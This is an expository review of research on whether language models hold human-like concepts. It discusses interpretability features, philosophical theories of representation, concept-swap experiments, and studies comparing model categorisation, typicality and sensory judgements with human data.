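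A similar test for the bridge could use the sentence "The capital of the state where the Golden Gate Bridge stands is". If the model uses the feature as a concept of the bridge, ablating it should weaken the model's preference for "Sacramento" but shouldn't change its answer when asked how many words the name contains. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because several other features are active on the bridge's name, and the one for phrases with "Golden Gate" might be enough for the model to identify California.

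### Getting the bridge wrong

A concept can be misapplied. Someone who mistakes a red suspension bridge in Lisbon for the Golden Gate Bridge has misapplied one, and a theory of concepts has to explain why this is a mistake. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. The bridge feature raises the same problem because it is weakly active on Alcatraz. That activity could be a small error in a feature that represents the bridge, or a correct response in one that represents a wider region of San Francisco.

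The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it fails to, because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. If the frog's state exists because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, it is in error when a bee activates it. For a language model, training would take the place of evolution, since it keeps the internal states that improve the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a less demanding view, which requires only that other people can judge whether a use of the concept is right or wrong. Language models plausibly meet that standard already.

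Predicting the next token seems to select for internal states that track text rather than bridges. Millière and Buckner report a reply by Mollo and Millière (2025), who say that selection for states that track the world happens mainly in post-training, the later stage when developers adjust a model to give answers that people prefer. People prefer true answers, so this stage can favour internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. On this view, a model doesn't need images or a body to represent the world, and having them would not be enough.

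Templeton and colleagues studied the post-trained version of Claude 3 Sonnet, but they mention that their method also works on the version before post-training. Suppose both versions contain the same Golden Gate Bridge direction, and it responds to the same inputs. If training history determines what a feature represents, the direction might represent only something about text in the earlier version but represent the bridge in the later one. Philosophers who hold this view of representation may accept this odd result. They would still need evidence that post-training preserved or strengthened the feature because it made answers about the bridge more accurate, and post-training might have had little to do with bridges.

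Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model's internal state misrepresents something, given a theory of what that state should represent. In their example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a probe to check whether the activation wrongly represents the subject as plural. If it does, they correct the activation and see whether the verb becomes singular. If the verb changes, the false representation probably caused the mistake.

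Researchers could look for photographs of the Lisbon bridge that the model misidentifies as the Golden Gate, then check whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on them and whether ablating it removes the mistake. Golden Gate Claude can't replace this test because the researchers set the feature's value themselves. Doing so may cause errors in the model's output, but it doesn't show that the feature activates on the wrong inputs.

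### Combining concepts freely

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed what he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange and that Alcatraz is closed must also be able to think that the bridge is closed and that Alcatraz is orange. A person who could think about the bridge only in connection with its colour would not have a concept of it.

Language models have a mixed record on behavioural tests of recombination. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures in artificial tests, but fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as a phrase nested more deeply than any in training. Later work attributes some of these failures to flaws in the tests. Evans's examples need only familiar structures, but a model could pass such tests without a reusable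 concept, by storing a bridge's colour, location and toll separately.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested for internal reuse, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a new method, the Jacobian lens, to find one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activation slightly along the "France" direction increases the model's tendency to output "France", now or later in the text, more than an equally small move in any other direction. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts so that it would not depend on any one context. The J-space is their name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

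They then swapped concepts. In a toy version, the direction for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "China" is (0, 1, 0), and an activation is (3, 0.5, 2). The swap exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0.5, 3, 2). (Real directions overlap, and the method allows for this.) China now has the strength France had, so the intervention stays much closer to the model's normal range than the steering in Golden Gate Claude.

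With the same swap, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for those of France. This would be hard to explain if the model represented France separately for each question. The researchers tried 16 such questions, about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The right answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

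This supports the generality constraint for some concepts, but 40% is far from free recombination. The failures are ambiguous because the model may handle small numbers without a general-purpose representation, or it may have one that the Jacobian lens doesn't capture.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested concepts that are needed to reach an answer but don't appear in the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers replaced the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the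 number, rather than that the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the direction for "6".

Some of what the model knows doesn't work this way. The researchers showed it passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the most active contents of the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, while the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts.

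The model therefore seems to have information about Spanish in at least two forms, one that guides its writing and one that it can use to name the language and reason about it. Only the second is much like a concept in Evans's sense. It is also the smaller part, since the J-space held only 6–7% of the variance in the model's overall representation of a concept. When the researchers swapped that part alone, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

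So the Golden Gate Bridge feature may have a clear meaning without being something the model can reason with. It isn't known how much of the feature lies in a J-space, because the J-space experiments used later models. The basic lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is longer, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases.

### Words and the things they name

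In an online discussion, one critic argued that SAEs find features of words and text, not features of reality. The critic used kings as an example. Conflicts between farmers and bandits explain why kings exist. A king has a body and affects his whole kingdom, and symbols such as the word "king" refer to him. The critic expected a language model to represent the symbols, and perhaps to have a direction for talk about farmers and bandits. But it would not represent the king's whole effect on his kingdom, because its training text contains only scattered pieces of that. By the same argument, the bridge feature would represent talk about the bridge.

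One reply was that the scattered pieces have something in common, so a model that has to predict them all benefits from working out once whether that thing is present. Later steps can reuse the result, which is more efficient than keeping many incomplete copies. The swap from France to China fits this reply, since one change altered the answers to several questions. Another commenter asked what would count as a feature that corresponds to reality. The question is fair because few historians could represent a king's whole effect on his kingdom, and most people who have a concept of a medieval king got it from words.

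The features are at least not tied to particular words. The bridge feature also responds to photographs of the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and swapped the model's internal directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". A critic could still argue that the model represents only a meaning shared by English and Chinese words, not size itself.

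Millière and Buckner describe a different reply, in which some philosophers apply Kripke's account of names to language models. The model learned the name "Golden Gate Bridge" from people whose own use of it traces back causally to the bridge, so the model's uses may also refer to the bridge, however little it knows about it. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a system built to continue past usage doesn't need this intention, and others argue that people don't need it either.

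This would answer the objection for the words a model produces. Extending the answer to the feature means inferring what an internal state represents from what a name refers to. That inference is plausible if the model uses the feature to determine when to produce the name. But referring to something requires very little knowledge of it, so successful reference can't show that the model's concept is as rich as a person's. The role of the senses in such a concept is a separate question.

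### Separate features and holism

Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words. Language models can seem to support it, because a word's embedding depends on how the word occurs with others, and the embedding's position matters only relative to those of other words. But if an activation is a sum of separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, each with its own meaning, then the meaning of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a sentence looks like a list of parts.

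One recent philosophical defence of holism concludes that the view survives this challenge as long as the features are countable. If that requires a definite number of features, the evidence from feature splitting casts doubt on whether the condition is met.

Holists can also reply that features can be separate without having independent meanings. A player can move a bishop without moving the other chess pieces, but it is a bishop because of its role in the whole game. Likewise, a feature's direction is only a list of numbers, and on Yetman's account what it represents depends partly on what the model does with it. For example, the California feature helps to produce "Sacramento" only in combination with the feature for capitals. Finding separate directions therefore doesn't refute holism, though it shows that researchers can change one part of an activation and get a fairly specific effect.

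Strict holism would make it almost impossible for a model to have a concept like ours. Millière and Buckner note that if a concept's meaning is its role in a network of inferences, a change anywhere in the network could change every meaning in it. Someone who learned that the toll had gone up would then have a new concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and no two people would share one. On a more moderate view, some connections matter more than others, and two concepts are alike to the extent that the more important connections match. Claude connects the bridge with its colour, San Francisco, fog and a toll, much as people do.

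The model may use those connections differently from the way people do. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run concept-like mechanisms alongside memorised phrases and crude rules of thumb, often for the same task. A model might therefore answer one question about the bridge by reasoning from its location and another by repeating a stock sentence, and the two answers could conflict. People also recite things without thinking, so the difference is one of degree. But if the model relies on such shortcuts much more than people do, its concept of the bridge could differ from ours even if it contained the same facts.

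## Whether models sort things and rank examples as people do

Researchers must compare a model with psychological data on whole categories to find out whether it groups birds together, or treats a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. They often need the model's activations for this, so most of this work uses open models rather than Claude.

### Sorting a thousand items

Shani and colleagues digitised three classic sets of ratings: 48 items in 8 categories from Rosch's 1973 work, 552 items in 10 categories from her 1975 study, and 449 items in 18 categories from a 1978 study by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. They give the total as 1,049 items in 34 categories, although the category counts for the three sets add up to 36. They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

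For each model, the researchers collected the static embedding of every item and its activation at every layer when the model read a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." They sorted the items with k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with K centres, then assigns each item to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its items. It repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. They set K to the number of human categories but gave the method no labels.

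They scored the match with the human categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here, I is the information the clusters share with the human categories, E is the amount they would share by chance, and M is the amount they would share if they matched perfectly. A perfect match scores 1 and a chance match about 0. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

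As a rough guide, with ten categories of equal size and evenly spread mistakes, a score of 0.45 means that about three items in ten are in the wrong cluster, and 0.60 means about two in ten. So the models group things broadly as people do, with many exceptions.

In English, larger models were not consistently better. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as modern models at their best layers. BERT-large is an encoder, trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Most current models are decoders, which predict the next word from the text before it. Encoders still did better when Shani and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the choice of training text doesn't seem to explain the difference.

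The researchers also tested one decoder, OLMo-7B, at 57 stages of its training. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, which is good evidence that the model learned the grouping.

The average of 0.45 for static embeddings is doubtful, however, because an appendix table lists these scores model by model and none exceeds 0.29. The table may contain labelling errors, since some of its scores are negative, which is impossible under this measure. But if the appendix scores are roughly right, the layers contribute much more to the grouping than the averages suggest. The 0.55 is also a best case, because the researchers used the human categories to choose the layer that matched them best.

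### Good and poor examples

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues checked whether the items that people rate as better examples are also closer to their category in the model's embeddings. They measured closeness by cosine similarity and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + …) / (n(n² − 1))

Each d is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings, and n is the number of items. Suppose people rank five birds in the order robin, sparrow, hawk, hen, penguin, and a model ranks them hawk, hen, robin, sparrow, penguin. Four of the birds differ by two places between the rankings, so the squared differences add up to 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

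Most of the models did no better than this hypothetical one. With static embeddings, Llama 3.1 70B's correlations with the three sets of ratings were between 0.12 and 0.16, and BERT-large's were between 0.25 and 0.38. Noise in Rosch's data can't be the main reason for these low correlations, because her raters' averages were very steady. BERT-large's correlations fell to between −0.12 and 0.15 at the later layer where it sorted items best.

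Word2Vec did better than any of the large decoders, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.44. So did the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, at 0.28 to 0.53. Differences in training are a likelier explanation than these small systems having a richer idea of a bird than Llama 3.1 70B. Training Word2Vec and CLIP directly adjusts how close their vectors are to each other, so closeness is a good guide to what they have learned. A decoder's training only adjusts its predictions, and the model may use its static embeddings in ways that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

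The paper also describes the measure in one place as an item's similarity to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and in another as the item's similarity to the centre of a cluster. Neither is quite the judgement Rosch asked people to make, and the models in this test did not answer any questions.

Models do better when the test is closer to Rosch's. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, recount a 2021 study by Misra and colleagues, who tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport", and a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, who obtained typicality ratings from ChatGPT. The studies used different models and items, so the following comparison is only approximate:

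| Source of the typicality score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Closeness of embeddings, most models | below 0.2 |
| Closeness of embeddings, Word2Vec | 0.35–0.44 |
| Test sentences | 0.24–0.41 |
| Ratings that the model writes | 0.60–0.64 |

The weak correlations in Shani and colleagues' test are therefore poor evidence that models lack a human-like ranking of examples. They show that the distances between embeddings don't clearly reflect such a ranking. A model may work out the ranking only when a prompt calls for it, or may have learned it from texts that discuss typical birds.

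### Whether models compress more than people

Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that models compress their categories more "optimally" than people do but lose meaning in the process. They score a way of sorting n items by adding two terms, and a lower total is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)/n

distortion = (the sum of every item's squared distance from the centre of its cluster)/n

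Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the clusters, and β sets the weight of the distortion. Complexity is the number of bits of information about an item's identity that one gains by learning its cluster. For eight items, it works out as follows:

| Clusters | Calculation | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of eight | 3 − (8 × 3)/8 | 0 bits |
| Two clusters of four | 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 | 1 bit |
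| Eight clusters of one | 3 − 0 | 3 bits |

Learning an item's cluster reveals nothing about which item it is when all eight items share one cluster, and identifies it completely when each item has its own. Distortion, by contrast, is highest with one cluster and zero with eight, since each item is then its own centre. A good score therefore requires a few tight clusters.

The human categories had a higher L than the k-means clusters for most values of K. Shani and colleagues infer that human concepts keep a useful "inefficiency" that models lack. But they calculated the distances for both groupings in the model's own embedding space. The calculation therefore used people's category assignments but not their representations of the items.

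A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model arranges four animals along a line by habitat, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6. People arrange them by kind, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 5 and the seal at 6. Every grouping into two pairs has a complexity of 1 bit, and β is 1:

| Grouping | L in the model's space | L in people's space |
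|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 7.25 | 1.25 |

Each system looks efficient in its own space but inefficient in the other's. Shani and colleagues' test corresponds only to the first column of numbers.

The k-means clusters were almost certain to do at least as well as the human categories on this test, because k-means works by reducing the squared distance between items and the centres of their clusters, which is exactly the distortion term. Unless the method gets stuck in a poor solution, no other sorting into the same number of clusters, including the human one, has lower distortion.

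The human categories could have made up for this with lower complexity if they had differed greatly in size, but Rosch's ten categories of 1975 each have 50 to 60 items. Their complexity is therefore within about 0.01 bits of the highest possible for ten clusters (log₂ 10, or 3.32). With ten clusters, k-means could do only very slightly worse on complexity, and should do at least as well on distortion.

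The result mainly confirms that the models' clusters and the human categories differ, which the AMI scores had already shown. It doesn't show that people compress less. To test that, researchers would have to score human categories in a space built from human similarity judgements. Colour naming is one domain where researchers have measured human efficiency directly. Imel and Zaslavsky's *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* describes people's trade-offs there as near-optimal.

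The old data sets may also make human categories look looser than they are. Rosch's 1973 items include the bat as a poor example of a bird, and the 1978 items include a sticking plaster as a poor example of clothing. Someone sorting freely might well leave both out of those categories. If the calculation keeps them in, it counts their distance from the other members as human inefficiency.

Finally, it isn't clear that L measures anything that affects what a model can do. Across 13 models trained to follow instructions, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This comparison gives little reason to think that people keep more detail in their concepts than models do, though that may well be true.

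### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used a "reverse dictionary" task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and must supply the word. The prompt gave worked examples, each with a description, an arrow and a word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The researchers took the activation at this last arrow, in the next-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept.

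The researchers mainly studied Llama 3 70B, before it was trained to follow instructions, using 1,854 everyday objects from a database called THINGS. Given a description of an object, the model supplied the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. To test whether it was copying, the researchers put the test description among the examples and paired it with a wrong word or a random string. When that was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word.

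The distances between concepts also became stable as the model was given more examples. Xu and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between objects after different numbers of examples. The pattern after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120, and from 24 examples onwards the correlation was about 0.97. With enough examples, therefore, the choice of examples had little effect on how the model arranged the objects.

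The researchers then tested these representations against several kinds of human data. FastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, served as a comparison:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 23 categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

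The word pairs come from a test that separates similarity from association. Most neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature reflected only association, but Xu and colleagues' result suggests that a model can represent similarity, at least when a definition directs it to a particular concept.

On the odd-one-out test, guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7%. Llama 3 70B scored a little over halfway between the two. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which is understandable because people saw pictures and the model only read descriptions.

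Xu and colleagues also extracted more specific judgements from the model. To rank animals by size, for example, they subtracted the activation for "ant" from that for "whale" and measured how far each animal lay in the resulting direction. Over 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The correlation was lowest for clothing and age. Testing particular properties tells us more about the model's concepts than a general similarity score, which may not show which properties it depends on.

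The model's numbers also predicted brain activity. Three people had looked at pictures of 720 of the objects while a scanner recorded their responses, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the activity at each point in the brain. Across much of the visual cortex, the fitted sums predicted responses to objects outside the fitting data. Like a probe, such a fit shows that an activation contains the relevant information, but not that the brain and the model organise or use it in the same way.

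The category result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model reads definitions, and definitions usually name the kind of thing they define. A definition of a robin will probably contain the word "bird" or "songbird". The researchers also tested word vectors that include knowledge from WordNet, a database of definitions and relations between words. These scored 85.1%, which suggests that much of the advantage over FastText could come from dictionary knowledge.

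### Why the two studies disagree

Xu and colleagues and Shani and colleagues differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Shani and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The item's name, alone or in a neutral sentence | A definition, after worked examples |
| Where the activation comes from | The item's name | The point just before the model supplies the name |
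| How researchers find categories | Clustering without labels | Comparison with the average of labelled members |
| Human data | Category membership and typicality | Similarity, categories, properties and brain activity |

Where the activation is taken from probably matters a great deal. Just after "robin", a decoder has to predict what comes next, which in a neutral sentence is likely to be a full stop, so its activation may contain a lot about punctuation and grammar. At the arrow after a definition, it has to predict the word being defined, so the activation should mainly concern the concept. This could also help explain why encoders did well in Shani and colleagues' test, since they were trained to recover a word from its surroundings.

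The result also depends on whether the method uses labels. Imagine twenty birds and twenty mammals, with ten of each living on land and ten in water. The first number of a toy activation is 0 for land and 10 for water, and the second is 1 for birds and −1 for mammals. K-means with K set to 2 separates land animals from water animals because they are so far apart, so each cluster is half birds and half mammals. But the average bird is at (5, 1) and the average mammal at (5, −1), and every animal is closer to the average of its own kind. A method that used labels to compute these averages and assigned each animal to the nearest one would score 100%, even if it left that animal out of the average.

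The two studies also measured similarity differently. Xu and colleagues relied mainly on rank correlation between activations because a few very large numbers can dominate cosine similarity. For example, (50, 1, −1) and (50, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, even though the signs of the last two numbers are reversed. For comparisons with human data, Xu and colleagues chose whichever measure matched the data best. This gave every method a fair chance but made the scores somewhat optimistic.

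Both conclusions can be true, because a model can contain the information that human categories depend on without arranging words by those categories in advance. Neither study tested whether the representations that Xu and colleagues extracted reproduce Rosch's typicality ratings, which would be the most direct way to connect the two studies.

It's harder to say which representation counts as the model's concept. A definition and worked examples prompt the model to identify one concept precisely, much as an experimenter's instructions do for a person. But Xu and colleagues warn that models don't necessarily use the representations formed under such prompts when they write ordinary text. If they don't, the representations would have the required human-like structure but wouldn't meet the requirement that the model use what it represents.

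### The same structure in different tasks

People's similarity judgements are fairly stable from one task to another. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, showed this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three sets of human data:

- lists of properties that Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had produced years earlier
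- choices by American workers of which of two things was more similar to a third
- ratings by other American workers of how similar two things were, on a scale from 1 to 7

The researchers used each set to calculate how far apart the 30 things were. The distances from the property lists accounted for 96% of the variation in the distances from the choices and 84% in those from the ratings. The distances from the choices and the ratings agreed less well, sharing 72% of their variation.

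Suresh and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and two of them to open models from Google's FLAN family. On any one task, the models' answers were fairly consistent with people's. But the structure of their answers varied much more between tasks than people's did, even within one model. Someone who knows what a lizard is should use the same knowledge to list its properties as to compare it with a snake, so this was evidence that the models' concepts were less unified than ours.

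The human agreement is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because half of the things were alive and half were tools, and the human data mostly reflected that division. Any task that separates snakes from hammers would produce high agreement, even if it arranged the snakes differently. The models are also old. Xu and colleagues found a very stable structure in Llama 3 70B, but they varied only the examples within one task, so this doesn't show whether newer models are consistent across tasks.

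Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the design choices that make a model's judgements more human-like. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects. From each model's answers they built a 30-dimensional map, which placed objects close together if the model had tended to choose them as similar. They compared these maps with one built from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by more than 12,000 people.

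Larger models matched the human map better on average, but so did models with other advantages that larger models tend to have. When the researchers analyzed all the design choices together, training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good match. Wider internal layers and the ability to take in longer texts also predicted a better match, while the number of parameters had no clear effect of its own. Models that had also learned from images did slightly worse than otherwise similar models, but the study included few of them. The paper's abstract lists the size of the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, among the strongest predictors, but it was not significant in the combined analysis.

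Training models to follow instructions probably improves their match with people at least partly by helping them express human-like structure they already have. The test required a model to answer a question with only the name of an object. A model without instruction training may misunderstand the task or answer erratically, and its map will then be poor whatever it represents internally. The match also correlated strongly (0.68) with a separate test of following instructions, and Xu and colleagues found human-like structure in models without such training.

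The most recent model in these comparisons is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues included to test a highly capable model. Several open models matched the human map better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on a hard reasoning test. FastText also did notably well for such a small, simple system. More capable models were generally more human-like in this study, but the relation seems to weaken among the most capable ones, and a model that reasons better won't necessarily group objects more as people do.

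### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Pedrotti and colleagues tested a more specific level of categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list as many types as they could for 187 everyday concepts, such as "dog", "fir" and "glass". They then gave eight open models the same task and compared the types people thought of most readily with those the models gave first.

Even the best model shared only about 24% of its top five types for each concept with people. For dogs, the Italian speakers' top five were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The best model's list had the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua. That difference is weak evidence that the model fails to understand what a dog is. How bad 24% is also depends on how much two groups of Italians would agree with each other, since the popularity of breeds and the order in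 which names come to mind vary for many reasons.

The models' invented types are a more serious difference. The researchers checked each answer against a large collection of Italian text. Even for the best model by this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, only 82% of the expressions appeared there. Some of the rest were reasonable phrases, such as a chest of drawers for toys. Others looked like real names but referred to nothing. The model had apparently learned how trees are named better than which trees there are. Along with red firs and Douglas firs, for example, it listed a "red fir of California" that Pedrotti and colleagues say doesn't exist.

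The models did much better when the researchers supplied the types and asked for the category. Pedrotti and colleagues gave each model up to ten types that people had named and compared the probabilities it assigned to sentences placing them in different categories. The models picked the right one of the 187 everyday concepts 84–98% of the time, but the right one of 12 broader categories, such as "plant" or "vehicle", only 38–64%.

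This looks like a gap in the hierarchy of categories, since people easily see that firs are plants, but the test may have made the models look better than they are with types and worse with broader categories. The names of types often contain the name of the everyday concept. For example, "abete di Natale", one Italian name for a Christmas tree, contains "abete", the word for fir. This overlap makes a sentence about types of fir more probable for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of trees, and the broader categories offer no such help.

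In another test, the models had to choose between the type that people produced most readily and the one they produced least readily. Llama 3.1 70B chose the more readily produced type in 61–73% of cases, depending on how many types people had listed for the concept (guessing would give 50%). Most models did better when people had produced one type clearly more readily than the other. This suggests the models are somewhat sensitive to which examples people find most natural, even though their own lists differed so much from people's.

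Results also vary by category. Models agreed with the Italian speakers most on foods and animals and least on body parts and furnishings. Studdiford and colleagues found nearly the reverse for similarity judgements, where models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. The two studies used different languages and models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is a reason not to call a model's concept of animals human-like based on one task.

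A larger vocabulary can also make a model's answers less like people's. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real types of orchid, while the list from ordinary speakers contained five, so most of the model's orchids count as disagreement with the speakers. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest that such models could help to build reference works for specialised subjects.

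## Whether the likeness comes from text, from the world or from efficient coding

Language models match people on some tests of categories but not others. There are three main explanations for the matches. Models may inherit human categories from human writing. Models and people may both find divisions that already exist in the world. Or they may arrive at similar categories because both need to convey a lot of information with limited means.

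| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Models match people best on whatever people often write about | Human-like categories that no text could have supplied |
| Convergence | Models that learned only from photographs arrive at the same divisions | Models that agree less as they improve, or agree only because their designs are alike |
| Efficient coding | Models sort even unfamiliar things into categories that convey a lot for their complexity | No trend towards efficiency when the category names are new |

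More than one of these explanations can be right. People write about the world, so a model that learns categories from text also learns some of the world's divisions. If human vocabularies are efficient, a model can learn efficient categories from text.

### What text leaves out

The explanation that assumes the least is that models inherit human-like concepts from text, since every language model learned from text. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, a paper from 2023, compared four families of models with knowledge bases such as Wikidata, a public database of facts. Bigger and better models organised concepts more like the knowledge bases. We would expect this if models inherit their concepts from text, but a model that had converged on the world's own divisions might also resemble Wikidata. A better test is to look in models for parts of human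 concepts that people rarely put into words.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales that people had used in two large surveys. (This is not the group behind the reverse-dictionary experiment.) Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a given part of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

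The researchers used the ratings to calculate how far apart the words were, separately for each group of scales, and correlated each model's distances with those of individual people. The average correlations for the OpenAI models were:

| | Non-sensory | Sensory | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two Google models together averaged about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. These correlations are low partly because individuals disagree. Correlations with people's average ratings were much higher on some scales. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.76 for touch.

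The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found that GPT-3.5 did on three of the seven non-sensory scales and on all eleven sensory and movement scales. They found the same for GPT-4 on none of the non-sensory scales, two of the six sensory scales and three of the five movement scales.

The paper's title slightly overstates the gap for the OpenAI models, whose distances between words were nearly as human-like on the sensory scales as on the non-sensory ones. The gap for movement is clearer, and it fits well with the idea that models inherit the likeness from text. People seldom write about what their arms or torso do when they deal with something, presumably because readers already know.

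Training on images seemed to help most on the scales that people's ratings tie closely to vision. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on these scales, and the strength of the tie to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way to reach that level.

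At first the models replied that they have no body and can't experience anything, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience a thing to how much "human beings" do. The ratings show what a model knows about human experience, which it could have learned second-hand. People also learn this way. Studies cited in the paper found that people born blind represent colours in much the same way as sighted people. They must have learned much of this from what others say.

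### Colours, notes and tastes

Text can convey more about perception than these results might suggest. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to judge how alike pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres were. The models' answers correlated significantly with people's judgements in all six cases and reproduced the colour wheel. The researchers had collected the human data for pitch and consonants themselves, so the models can't have memorised those data. They regard the result as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more.

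Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for the same structure inside four small open models. They gave each model prompts such as "The description of color given as #9B081A" (a dark red) and recorded the last token's activation in every layer. They compared the distances between these activations with how far apart people judge the colours to be, and did the same for emotions, musical pitch and taste.

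The early layers had little human-like structure. In the middle layers, colours formed a ring like the colour wheel and pitches formed an arc, but both became distorted in later layers. Emotions kept their arrangement through most of the later layers. Taste was the weakest case. Its overall map looked right at its best layer, but the finer comparisons between pairs of tastes were poor and the results were noisy.

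The codes don't look like colours, so the models must have computed the ring from what they had learned. Perhaps it disappears later because the last layers have to choose the next token, and a colour wheel is of little use for that. Singh and Chopra don't claim to know why, and they warn that a similar arrangement is not evidence of human-like perception. Because the ring disappears, a researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the model has no human-like arrangement of colours.

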